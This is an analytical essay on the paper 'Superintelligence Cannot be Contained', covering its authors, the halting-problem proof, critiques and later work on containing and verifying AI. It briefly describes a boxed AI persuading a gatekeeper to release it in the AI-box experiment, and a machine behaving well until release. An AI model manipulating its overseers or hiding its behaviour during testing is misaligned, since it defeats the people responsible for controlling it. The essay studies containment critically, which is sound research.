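# Manuel Cebrián and "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained": the paper, its two versions and its press coverage

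## The paper, its authors and the ideas it relies on

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. They conclude from this that nobody can totally contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent they describe, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

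The theorem is narrow, and its proof takes about half a page. Most people heard of it through the much broader headline of a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which many outlets repeated. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably conclude that mathematicians had ruled out safe superintelligence. The paper's reception is worth studying because of this gap between the headline and the theorem. Understanding the gap requires only a little computability theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with what algorithms can and cannot do.

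### From preprint to press release

Iyad Rahwan, one of the six authors, posted the first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), on a public preprint server on 4 July 2016. The online magazine Motherboard (2016) covered it four days later. The authors submitted a revised version to the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in June 2020, and the journal published it in its special track on AI and Society in January 2021 (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021). The result became news that month, four and a half years after it was first posted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development issued a press release, *Computer Scientists* (2021), on 11 January. Two days later IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid where one of the authors worked, posted its own adaptation, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial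 Intelligence* (2021).

Manuel Alfonseca, a professor at the engineering school of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, is the first author of both versions. Manuel Cebrián, who published without the accent, is the second. Cebrián earned his doctorate in computer science at Alfonseca's university with a thesis on plagiarism networks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Manuel Cebrian*. His field was computational social science, which uses computing and large data sets to study how people behave in groups. His best-known work had little to do with Turing machines. In 2009 he was part of the team that won a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, by recruiting volunteers over social media to find red balloons in scattered locations.

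In 2016 Cebrián worked in Melbourne at Data61, the data unit of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. By 2021 he was in Berlin, leading the Digital Mobilization Group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. He later returned to Spain as a senior scientist at the Spanish National Research Council, and died on 31 March 2026, aged 45, according to a memorial page, Online Tribute's *Manuel Cebrian*.

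Rahwan made a similar move, from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Berlin, where he directed the Center for Humans and Machines, which included Cebrián's group. Antonio Fernández Anta was at IMDEA Networks throughout. Andrés Abeliuk went from the University of Melbourne to the University of Chile, though the press release lists him at the University of Southern California. Lorenzo Coviello is listed at Google in the preprint and at the University of California San Diego in the journal, with a note that he did the work before Google hired him.

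### Bostrom's question

The paper starts from a problem in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom treats the relation between people and a superintelligence as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act in its interests and needs some assurance that the agent will do so. Here the agent is a superintelligence far cleverer than the people it acts for. Bostrom calls the task of getting it to act in their interests the control problem, and sorts the proposed answers into two classes.

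Capability control limits what the machine can do. One example is boxing, which in its extreme form means sealing the computer in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, with no connection to anything outside. A machine with no way to affect the world cannot do useful work such as curing diseases, but if its keepers open a channel to make it useful, it might manipulate them through that channel.

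Motivation selection means shaping the machine's goals. Its designers might write ethical principles into the program, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Bostrom worries that a machine controlled this way could take its goals too literally. A machine with the goal of maximizing happiness might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts because that would be efficient.

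Alfonseca and colleagues summarize these methods and their weaknesses, but their theorem is about whether anyone could build a general procedure that examines a program and its input and determines whether the run will do harm, rather than about each method individually. They also use the name "control problem" more narrowly than Bostrom does, to mean allowing a program to run if and only if it is harmless. A designer who gives one particular machine good motives has made progress on Bostrom's problem without building such a test. The two senses are easy to confuse, and the word "control" in the headline could mean either.

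### Turing machines and decision problems

Proving that no algorithm can do something requires a definition of an algorithm. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 while working on the foundations of mathematics, and Alonzo Church called Turing's devices "Turing machines" in a review the following year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines*.

A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a finite table of rules. At every step it reads the symbol in the current cell. The rule for that symbol and the machine's current state determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it reaches a designated halt state. Turing machines are impractical for everyday computing, but computer scientists work on the assumption, known as the Church-Turing thesis, that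 they can compute anything that any algorithm can. So a proof that no Turing machine can do a task applies to every programming language and every computer anyone has built.

A universal Turing machine takes as input a coded description of another machine *T*, followed by an input for *T*, and produces whatever *T* would have produced. An ordinary computer does much the same when it runs software, except that its memory is finite. The proofs below rely on the fact that a program is also text, so one program can take another as its input. A program can even take its own text as input without paradox. For example, a word counter can count the words in its own source code.

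A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about a whole set of possible inputs, such as "is this number prime?" A solution is an algorithm that always finishes and gives the right answer for every input. The problem is decidable if a solution exists and undecidable otherwise. Primality is decidable, since an algorithm can try all the smaller divisors. An algorithm that gave the wrong answer for even one number, or ran forever on it, would not be a solution.

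### The halting problem

Does a given program, run on a given input, ever stop? Sometimes the answer is obvious. This program, which comes from a critical reply to the paper by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), plainly halts:

```
print("I am not dangerous")
```

This one plainly does not, because it repeats an empty instruction for as long as the condition "True" is true:

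```
while True:
    pass
```

It is harder to tell whether some other programs will halt. For example, a program a few lines long can search through positive whole numbers for a solution to *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody knew whether such a program would halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, showed that it runs forever.

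Someone who runs the program and sees it stop has the answer. If it is still running after a year, they have learned almost nothing, since it might stop the next day. A complete method would be a tester, called *halts(p, x)*, that always finishes and returns "yes" if program *p* stops on input *x* and "no" if it does not.

No such tester can exist. The usual proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, begins by supposing that someone has built one. Anybody could then use it as a component in a new program, *q*, which takes the text of a program *p* as its input:

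```
q(p):
    if halts(p, p) returns "yes": loop forever
    if halts(p, p) returns "no":  stop
```

*q* uses the tester to check whether *p* halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When *q* runs on its own text, the tester has to return an answer for *halts(q, q)*.

- Suppose it returns "yes", meaning that *q* stops on *q*. Then by its first line *q* loops forever, and the tester was wrong.
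- Suppose it returns "no", meaning that *q* runs forever on *q*. Then by its second line *q* stops, and the tester was wrong again.

Every part of *q* except the tester is ordinary programming, so the assumption that a perfect tester exists must be false, which means the halting problem is undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues credit this result to Turing and Church, as many textbooks do. Hamkins and Nenu found that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this argument. Turing did prove that closely related problems are undecidable, and one of them, whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis put the name "halting problem" into print in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified credit to Turing is reasonable, and the question of credit doesn't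 affect the mathematics.

The proof shows that every proposed tester fails on some program, but it does not produce a single program on which all testers fail. The *q* built to foil one tester may be easy for another, which will have its own *q*. For any one program and input, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either the one that always returns "yes" or the one that always returns "no" gets that case right, though someone still has to find out which. "Undecidable" means that no single method works for all programs, which does not rule out predicting what a particular program will do.

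The same goes for large collections of programs, so long as they are finite. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines with five states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. They checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line. In both versions of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues had pointed to about 40 machines with five states that nobody had yet proved to run forever, as a sign of how hard such questions become even for tiny programs. The example illustrated the difficulty fairly, but those machines were only unsolved, not undecidable, and people have now solved them.

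### Reduction

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, without a new paradox for each. The proof shows that a solution to the new problem could be used to solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem can't be solved, the new problem can't be either. Alfonseca called reduction "a standard methodology in theoretical computer science" when Motherboard wrote to him about the preprint.

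Take the question whether a program will ever print the word "hello". Suppose someone has a perfect hello-checker. To find out whether some machine *T* halts on input *I*, write this program:

```
run T on I, with its own printing switched off
print("hello")
```

The second line runs only if the first one finishes, so the new program prints "hello" if *T* halts on *I* and otherwise prints nothing. The hello-checker's answer about this program is therefore also the answer to the halting question. The checker needs only the program's text, so nobody has to run the program. Because this works for every *T* and every *I*, the hello-checker would be a perfect halting tester, and no such tester exists.

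The direction of the argument confuses people. The proof has to show that the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable, is a special case of detecting "hello". Showing that a halting tester could help to detect "hello" would prove nothing, because an easy problem can also be solved with a very powerful tool. Alfonseca and colleagues prove their theorem in the same way, with an act that harms humans in place of the printed word.

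### Rice's theorem

The "hello" example generalizes, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers a very wide range of questions about programs, but its exact wording matters.

Every program computes a partial function, which means it may stop and return a result on some inputs and run forever on others. The symbol *φₚ* denotes the partial function that program *p* computes. Suppose a property of programs meets two conditions.

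1. It depends only on the function. If *φₚ = φᵣ*, then *p* and *r* either both have the property or both lack it, however different their code.
2. It is non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

Rice's theorem states that every such property is undecidable. The proof uses the same method as the hello argument. Suppose that programs which never return anything lack the property (if they have it, the proof works with its opposite), and let *b* be a program that has it. We can then write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, discards the result, and behaves like *b*. If *T* halts on *I*, the new program computes the same function as *b* and so has the property. Otherwise it never returns anything and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore also be a test for halting.

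One example from the paper is checking whether an arbitrary machine is a password checker, meaning that it accepts exactly one input. The theorem applies because the answer depends only on what the machine computes. It does not apply to questions about the text of the code, such as whether a program is under a hundred lines long, which can be settled by counting. It also does not apply to some questions about how a program runs. For example, whether a program takes more than a thousand steps on the input 0 is decidable, because one can run it for a thousand steps and see whether it has stopped.

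Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as the claim that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. The number of states is a non-trivial property, but one can read it off the rule table. The error doesn't affect their main theorem, which they prove by direct reduction without using Rice's theorem. It matters more for a second claim, that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived because "display superintelligence" is a property of the kind Rice's theorem covers. That reasoning holds only if superintelligence depends solely on which function a machine computes, regardless of how fast it does so. A program that finds perfect chess moves by searching every possible game, which would take far longer than the age of the universe, computes the same function as one that finds those moves in a second. Rice's theorem would apply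 only if the two programs counted as equally intelligent, and most people, probably including Bostrom, would say they aren't.

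## The proof and the objections to its premises

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine by minimum requirements. It runs a program *R*, which takes the state of the world, *D*, as input, and it acts on the world according to the output, *R(D)*. The program must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. The definition does not require the machine to be clever, so a laptop attached to a robot arm would qualify, leaving aside limits on memory. Such a broad definition makes it easier to prove an impossibility result, but the result is then harder to apply to the machines people worry about.

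Such a machine is "containable" if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is "a reason to predict" that they will hurt people, and otherwise leaves it free to act. The formal version consists of two functions:

```
Harm(R, D):
    if R(D) is harmful to humans: return TRUE
    otherwise:                    return FALSE

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) is TRUE: disable R(D)
    otherwise:             allow R(D)
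```

*Harm* must finish and give the right answer for every program and every input. Anyone who had *Harm* could write *Control* in two lines, so the proof is about *Harm*. The proof assumes that somebody has already defined harm precisely enough for a program to use, which makes the would-be controller's task easier.

### Theorem 1

The proof works like the "hello" example. It uses one more program, which takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I* for it:

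```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

*HarmHumans()* stands for any explicit routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time. The first line can't hurt anyone, since a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. So *HaltHarm* harms people if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

Suppose a perfect *Harm* exists and is run with *HaltHarm* as the program and the pair *(T, I)* as the input. It always returns an answer, and the answer is TRUE exactly when *T* halts on *I*. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the harming problem is undecidable (Theorem 1).

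Alfonseca and colleagues also write that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate *R(D)* in isolation. This isn't true of every program, since a checker can clear a one-line program that prints a greeting just by reading it. The proof doesn't depend on the claim, because it rules out a perfect checker whether or not the checker works by simulation.

Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that containment may depend on how a machine computes as well as on what it outputs. A machine could write a dangerous secret into its memory, erase it, and then return an innocent answer, but anyone watching the memory would have learned the secret. Rice's theorem covers only input-output behavior, so it would not settle whether this kind of containment is decidable. Fox grants that harm is undecidable as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* defines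 it. Theorem 1 probably holds even if harm also depends on how a machine computes, because its proof doesn't use Rice's theorem. The reduction needs only a harmless way to run *T* on *I* and something harmful to do afterwards, and a program can still have both if it can encode its intermediate steps so that they reveal nothing.

### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Assumption 2 is meant to connect *HaltHarm*, a program that nobody would build, to superintelligence. It has three parts: *R* can simulate a universal Turing machine, *D* can include any input that a universal machine could run, and the language of *R* contains the operation *HarmHumans()*. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligent machine is, for their purposes, a "super-set of the Turing machines", and conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable.

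This step is the weakest in the paper. A universal machine can simulate every Turing machine, but it is still one machine, and what it does to the world depends on its own program. Consider this one:

```
Lamp(T, I):
    run T on I
    switch on a lamp
```

*Lamp* can simulate anything, and it acts on the world. No algorithm can predict, for every input, whether the lamp will come on. But predicting whether *Lamp* will harm anyone is easy, because it never will. This is true even if the programming language also contains *HarmHumans()*, since a program need not use every operation in its language. A universal simulator with no connection to the outside world is an even simpler case.

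This argument makes harm undecidable for one fixed machine only if the machine has a further feature. For every pair *(T, I)*, an algorithm must be able to find an input that makes the machine run *T* on *I*, do harm if the run finishes, and do none if it doesn't. *HaltHarm* is designed to have this feature. A superintelligence would also have it if it faithfully executed any program loaded into it, and the word "programmable" in the paper's definition may be meant that way. But such a machine is plainly dangerous, because it harms people when given a *T* that halts immediately. Corollary 3 therefore can't apply to a machine that would never harm anyone on any input. For that machine, a checker that always returns FALSE is correct. Finding out that the machine is safe might still be extremely hard, but the proof doesn't address that difficulty.

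A different version of the corollary does hold. It concerns all possible superintelligent programs rather than one machine. Suppose that at least one of them, *S*, is harmless. Add to *S* a background process that runs *T* on *I* and calls *HarmHumans()* if the run finishes. The new program is about as capable as *S*, though a little slower, and it harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A checker that was right about every superintelligent program would therefore solve the halting problem. (If no harmless superintelligence were possible, the checker could return TRUE every time.) So nobody can build a checker that works for every superintelligence, but developers don't need one to find out whether their own system is safe.

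### What counts as containment

The paper's conclusion also depends on how much it demands of a controller. Here is a controller that never lets a superintelligence harm anyone:

```
Refuse(R, D):
    disable R(D)
```

A controller that blocks every run is computable and perfectly safe. It fails only the requirement to allow harmless runs, but a machine that never runs is useless. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same objection to sealing an AI in a Faraday cage. Their theorem therefore shows that no controller can block every harmful run while allowing every harmless one.

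Many useful controllers are possible between *Refuse* and a perfect one. For example, a controller could allow a run only if it comes with a proof of harmlessness that a computer can check. Such a controller would never permit harm, provided the definition of harm was right. The theorem guarantees that it would refuse some harmless runs for lack of a proof, but doesn't establish whether anyone would need those runs.

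Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works this out in detail for a gatekeeper who must decide whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. For a rule such as "never open the safe", watching a program long enough will expose any violation, but no checkable list of approved programs can include every safe one and no unsafe one. The omitted programs need not be enormous, since any sound list whose description takes *n* bits leaves out a safe program of roughly *n* bits. The paper's positive result covers the case where the gatekeeper is obliged to admit only some programs. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that contains all of those and nothing forbidden, and doesn't need a verdict on every other program.

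The undecidability result also holds only when runs have no time limit. Suppose we ask whether *R(D)* will call *HarmHumans()* within its first million steps. In the paper's idealized setting, the checker has *R* and the whole of *D* and can simulate the run in isolation, so it can simulate a million steps and check whether the call occurs. This always finishes and gives the right answer. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must, for some programs, take essentially the whole time limit, so a guarantee covering a year of operation could take about a year to produce.

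A controller can do even better in this setting if it doesn't have to decide in advance. It can run *R(D)* one step at a time, check each instruction before executing it, and stop the machine if the next one is *HarmHumans()*. This prevents all harm and never interrupts a harmless run. It doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the controller never predicts whether the run will reach the harmful instruction, whereas the function *Control(R, D)* must accept or reject the whole run before it starts. But the controller arguably meets the paper's verbal definition of containment, since there is "a reason to predict" harm when the next instruction is *HarmHumans()*.

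One early reader of the preprint made a similar point in an online discussion in July 2016. The reader imagined a world where the only way to harm people is to press a big red button. No general procedure can tell whether a computer able to press the button will ever do so. But an engineer might still build a useful machine that has no access to the button, or add a device that destroys the machine if it gets too close.

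The best reply is that the real world has no such button. Harm can come from a long series of actions that each look innocent, and a machine that can talk to people can get them to act for it. The reader conceded that isolating a machine from every means of harm might be impossible in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He succeeded in three of five attempts, according to Fox. This is a serious worry, but the proof makes no use of it. It is about human psychology and the complexity of the world, and would be just as serious if the halting problem were decidable.

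Later authors sometimes miss the difference between predicting a whole run and stopping a harmful step. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the paper as showing that it is undecidable "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm. Theorem 1 doesn't show this. A proof for single actions would have to model the world's response to each action as a computation that might never end, and the paper's proof contains no model of the world.

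### Particular programs

CSER, the Cambridge center, responded in February 2021, after the journal version had attracted press attention. Its main objection was that engineers need to predict only the programs they write, not arbitrary ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers have used formal verification to prove mathematically that an entire operating system meets its specification. CSER added that writing a program whose behavior is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort".

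Some evidence on that last point now comes from Pérez-Acle, who ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat their own checker, and found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". But hard cases can be simple. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026, so nobody could certify this particular program, even though it is short and easy to read and testing it for a million steps reveals nothing wrong.

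CSER's second argument challenged Assumption 2. An AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face would not need to execute arbitrary subroutines, so its designers could build it not to. People can act as universal machines with paper and pencil, but they choose procedures that serve some purpose. A superintelligence would presumably choose subroutines that were likely to finish and help with its task. CSER still called the unintended consequences of complex programs "a great potential source of risk", and did not claim that its argument made advanced AI easy to predict.

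Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected the appeal to verification in both the 2016 preprint and the journal version. They wrote that verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those used in train scheduling. The superintelligence Bostrom has in mind would run on programs in Turing-complete languages (languages that can express any algorithm), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as input. They thought these features unavoidable in a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

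The point about languages is weak, because a language that can express unpredictable programs can also express predictable ones, such as a one-line program that prints a greeting. The point about inputs is much stronger. Engineers need a model of trains and tracks to verify that a train scheduler is safe. For a machine that advises governments on epidemics, they would need a model of how societies respond to advice, and nobody has one that is close to good enough. CSER's suggestion about subroutines is also less convincing now in one respect, since AI systems routinely write programs and submit them for execution, which gives Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper programs to check. All this makes it plausible that nobody will fully verify a useful superintelligence. But that is a forecast about engineering, which Theorem 1 does little to support and which could turn out wrong if someone finds a good design.

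### Earlier and later results

The mathematics was not new. CSER traced the core of the argument to Rice's work of 1953. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) was a precedent for applying it to machine ethics. That paper adapts the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In its version, an apparently reformed villain delivers the control software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is sound and detain her if it could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. There is one right choice, everything is deterministic, and the robot has all the information, yet no algorithm can choose correctly in every such case. The 2021 paper does not cite this work.

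Englert and colleagues drew a different practical lesson from the same kind of theorem. They recommended that regulators require producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification, so that a guard wouldn't have to judge arbitrary software. Alfonseca and colleagues considered such techniques unusable for superintelligence.

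Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, follow the same constructive approach. They use Rice's theorem to show that no verifier can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether all its outputs will satisfy a "judge", a function that approves or rejects an output given its input. They then propose building AI systems that always halt, using only components with proven properties. An ordinary neural network already halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input is always *L* bits long, the question is decidable, because a checker can try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. This is hopeless in practice, since 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, allow roughly 10³⁰¹ inputs. Cleverer methods may help in particular cases, but Großmann reports a 2026 proof by Agarwal that the general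 problem is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so computer scientists expect no method to be efficient in every case.

Melo and colleagues also offer a less demanding option, which is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any rejected output with a dummy output that the judge accepts. Running a network in a loop, as AI agents do, could remove the guarantee that it halts, so the researchers add a counter that eventually forces it to stop.

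Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its behavior decidable, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. Englert and colleagues had already proved this in 2014. For any program *B* and input *y*, one can write a new program that, given an input of length *n*, runs *B* on *y* for *n* steps. If *B* finishes in that time, the new program throws the railway switch, and otherwise it stops. The new program always halts quickly, but some input will make it throw the switch if and only if *B* eventually halts on *y*, which is undecidable in general. Guaranteed halting makes such questions decidable only if the inputs also have a fixed maximum size.

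Theorem 1 no longer applies to the proposal once that condition is added, because it excludes programs like *HaltHarm*. The condition is also a milder restriction than the train-scheduling comparison suggests, since developers can put time and input limits on almost anything. The proposal doesn't refute the theorem, which Melo and colleagues accept, and it leaves most of the practical problem to the judge. If the AI outputs a program for someone else to run, the judge has to decide whether that program will do harm, which is the harming problem again, even though the AI itself halted promptly. A cautious judge could reject every program it couldn't clear, but it would then reject some good ones. Melo and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem" and that their article "rephrases established theorems".

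Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the restriction to finite, halting machines does not remove the difficulty. A checker can search one fixed finite system exhaustively, but no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite configurations, or decide in general whether a program that rewrites itself will still be safe after the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

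The two theorems don't support that conclusion. They rule out a method that works for all self-modifying programs, but a particular program can be easy to certify. For example, a program that keeps adding harmless answers to a lookup table never stops changing what it computes, and it stays harmless. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that designers can avoid the theorem about rewriting by limiting the system to a small, fixed set of permitted modifications, though this reduces its ability to improve itself. The size of that reduction depends on the design, and the theorem gives no estimate of it.

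## What changed between the 2016 and 2021 versions

The title, Theorem 1, its proof, Assumption 2 and Corollary 3 are almost word for word the same in the preprint and the journal version, apart from some corrected English, so the objections to the proof apply equally to both. Alfonseca and colleagues revised the surrounding text, where they interpret the proof for readers, and most of their revisions make the claim more modest.

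The preprint was already more modest than its title in one place, the closing discussion, which hardly changed. There, Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, "confident, for all practical purposes", that it won't. They write that it is "not obvious" whether anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, and that computability theory cannot answer that question.

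### Changes in wording

| Passage | Preprint (2016) | Journal version (2021) | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, main claim | "such containment" is impossible in principle | "total containment" is impossible in principle | Narrower |
| Abstract, last sentence | The necessary simulations are "theoretically (and practically) infeasible" | They are "theoretically (and practically) impossible" | Stronger |
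| Heading above the proof | "Containment is Incomputable" | "Total Containment Is Incomputable" | Narrower |
| List of definitions | No entry for the halting problem | An entry, noting that the theorem leaves some programs predictable | Narrower |
| After Corollary 3 | No comment | A paragraph on approximate solutions | Narrower |
| Busy beaver example | The problem is undecidable | It is undecidable in general, but not for a given size | Narrower |

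The word "total" fits the theorem, which rules out only a controller that is right about every program and every input. But the authors never define "total containment", and a reader could easily take it to mean sealing a machine off completely, as in a Faraday cage, which they treat as possible but wasteful.

The change from "infeasible" to "impossible" is harder to defend. A universal Turing machine can simulate any program, so the simulation is possible in theory, but it may never finish, in which case the people watching may never learn the outcome. In practice, simulating a superintelligence together with the state of the world would take an enormous amount of computation, so "infeasible" was accurate.

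The new entry for the halting problem also contains a mistake. It defines the problem as "a general algorithm" that always predicts whether a program will halt, but the key result about the halting problem is that no such algorithm exists.

### The reframed question

In the preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the proof by supposing that someone has written down "a perfectly reliable set of control strategies" guaranteeing that a superintelligence harms nobody. They then ask whether we could guarantee successful containment. The literal answer is yes, because the strategies already guarantee it. Presumably they meant to suppose that someone had specified perfectly what the machine must not do, and to ask whether a program could enforce the specification.

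The journal version starts from a different situation, in which a superintelligence is already perfectly confined and human experts test it to decide whether to let it out. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether the experts could be sure of verifying correctly that it is harmless. They quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thought that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances".

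This question fits the theorem much better, since *Harm(R, D)* is a verification procedure. It also changes the problem from keeping the machine contained to deciding when to release it. The 2021 version assumes, for the sake of argument, that a kind of containment is possible, although its title seems to deny this.

The fit still isn't exact, because experts testing one machine don't need a procedure that works on every program. Some good reasons to worry about their tests don't depend on the halting problem. For example, a clever machine might behave well until its release, and no finite set of tests covers every situation it will meet.

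### Approximate solutions

The most important addition is the paragraph after Corollary 3. Alfonseca and colleagues write there that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem, but that researchers have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This conclusion is much less alarming than "cannot be contained", since people accept small error rates in many other safety tests. Alfonseca and colleagues cite two works on the halting problem for the claim about error rates, but neither fully supports it.

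One is *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (2005), by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler. They consider testers that sometimes answer wrongly, and ask what share of instances of a given size, each a program with an input, a tester must get wrong. Their main results are about "dense" programming systems, in which the programs equivalent to any given program make up at least a fixed share of all programs, however long programs get. They prove that valid programs in BF, a language with only eight characters, form such a system. A loop at the start of a BF program never runs, so it can contain any valid code without changing what the program does. Every program therefore has many longer programs that do the same thing.

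For dense systems, Köhler and colleagues prove that there is a fixed error rate above zero that every tester reaches or exceeds at infinitely many sizes. They also prove that for any target error rate above zero, some tester meets the target at infinitely many sizes. This low-error tester is not very useful. It starts with an estimate of the share of instances of a given size that will halt, runs them all in parallel until about that share has stopped, and classifies the rest as never halting. One estimate from a short list must be nearly right at infinitely many sizes, but the proof doesn't identify the estimate or the sizes.

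Error rates also depend heavily on which programs are counted. Most long strings of BF characters have mismatched brackets and are not valid programs. If they are counted anyway, a tester that always answers "never halts" is right almost every time without examining the programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2005), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, gave an algorithm that decides almost all instances for Turing machines, but warned that the proof is sensitive to the model of computation. The situation is unclear for everyday programming languages. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) restates the lower limit on errors and describes it as "surprisingly difficult" to find out whether C++ meets a closely related condition.

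The other citation is to a 2018 algorithm by Calude and Dumitrescu, who restate it in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem* (2020). It runs a program up to a time limit and, if the program is still going, classifies it as non-halting. The user picks an acceptable error rate, and the algorithm sets the limit so that only that share of halting programs would take longer. This does allow an arbitrarily small error rate, but only relative to an assumed distribution of running times, and Calude and Dumitrescu concede that the choice of distribution "can be rather subjective and hard to substantiate".

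In the 2020 paper they instead estimate the limit from a sample. By their formula, one could time about 92,000 halting programs and set the limit at the time by which 99.5% of them had stopped. One could then be 99% confident that at most 1% of halting programs drawn in the same way take longer. This confidence would not extend to a superintelligence, however, because it would not be a program drawn at random.

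This algorithm is wrong only about programs that would have halted after the limit. In *HaltHarm*, halting leads to harm, so every mistake would be a harmful program declared safe. A controller that refuses every run is wrong only when it blocks a harmless one. An overall error rate combines both kinds of mistake, although blocking a harmless run loses some benefit and allowing a harmful one could be a catastrophe.

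Finally, the 2021 version extends these results from halting to harm without an argument. A reduction can show that a problem is undecidable without preserving error rates. Köhler and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate some versions of the halting problem better than others, even though each version is reducible to the others. The new paragraph is right that an imperfect checker may be useful, but neither citation establishes that the error rate for harm can be made arbitrarily small.

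### Busy beavers

Both versions illustrate the difficulty of containment with the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Among the two-symbol Turing machines with *n* states that eventually halt when started on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most nonblank symbols on the tape. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a controller that must block busy beavers instead of harmful programs.

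In the preprint of "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained", this job is defined as checking whether a machine leaves more than *k* symbols, rather than whether it leaves the most. The definition is correct in the journal version. No algorithm can do the job for every *n*, which is easiest to see by counting steps instead of symbols. Let *S(n)* be the largest number of steps that any halting machine with *n* states takes from a blank tape. Anyone who could compute *S(n)* could solve the halting problem for blank tapes by running any *n*-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, concluding that it would never halt.

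In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues correctly added that the problem can still be decidable "for a given *n*", and that undecidability means the algorithm's complexity must grow without limit as *n* grows. Suppose one program could find the busy beaver for every *n*. For a large enough *n*, a machine with fewer than *n* states could use this program to find the *n*-state busy beaver, imitate it, and then write one more symbol. The smaller machine would then write more symbols than the *n*-state busy beaver, which is impossible.

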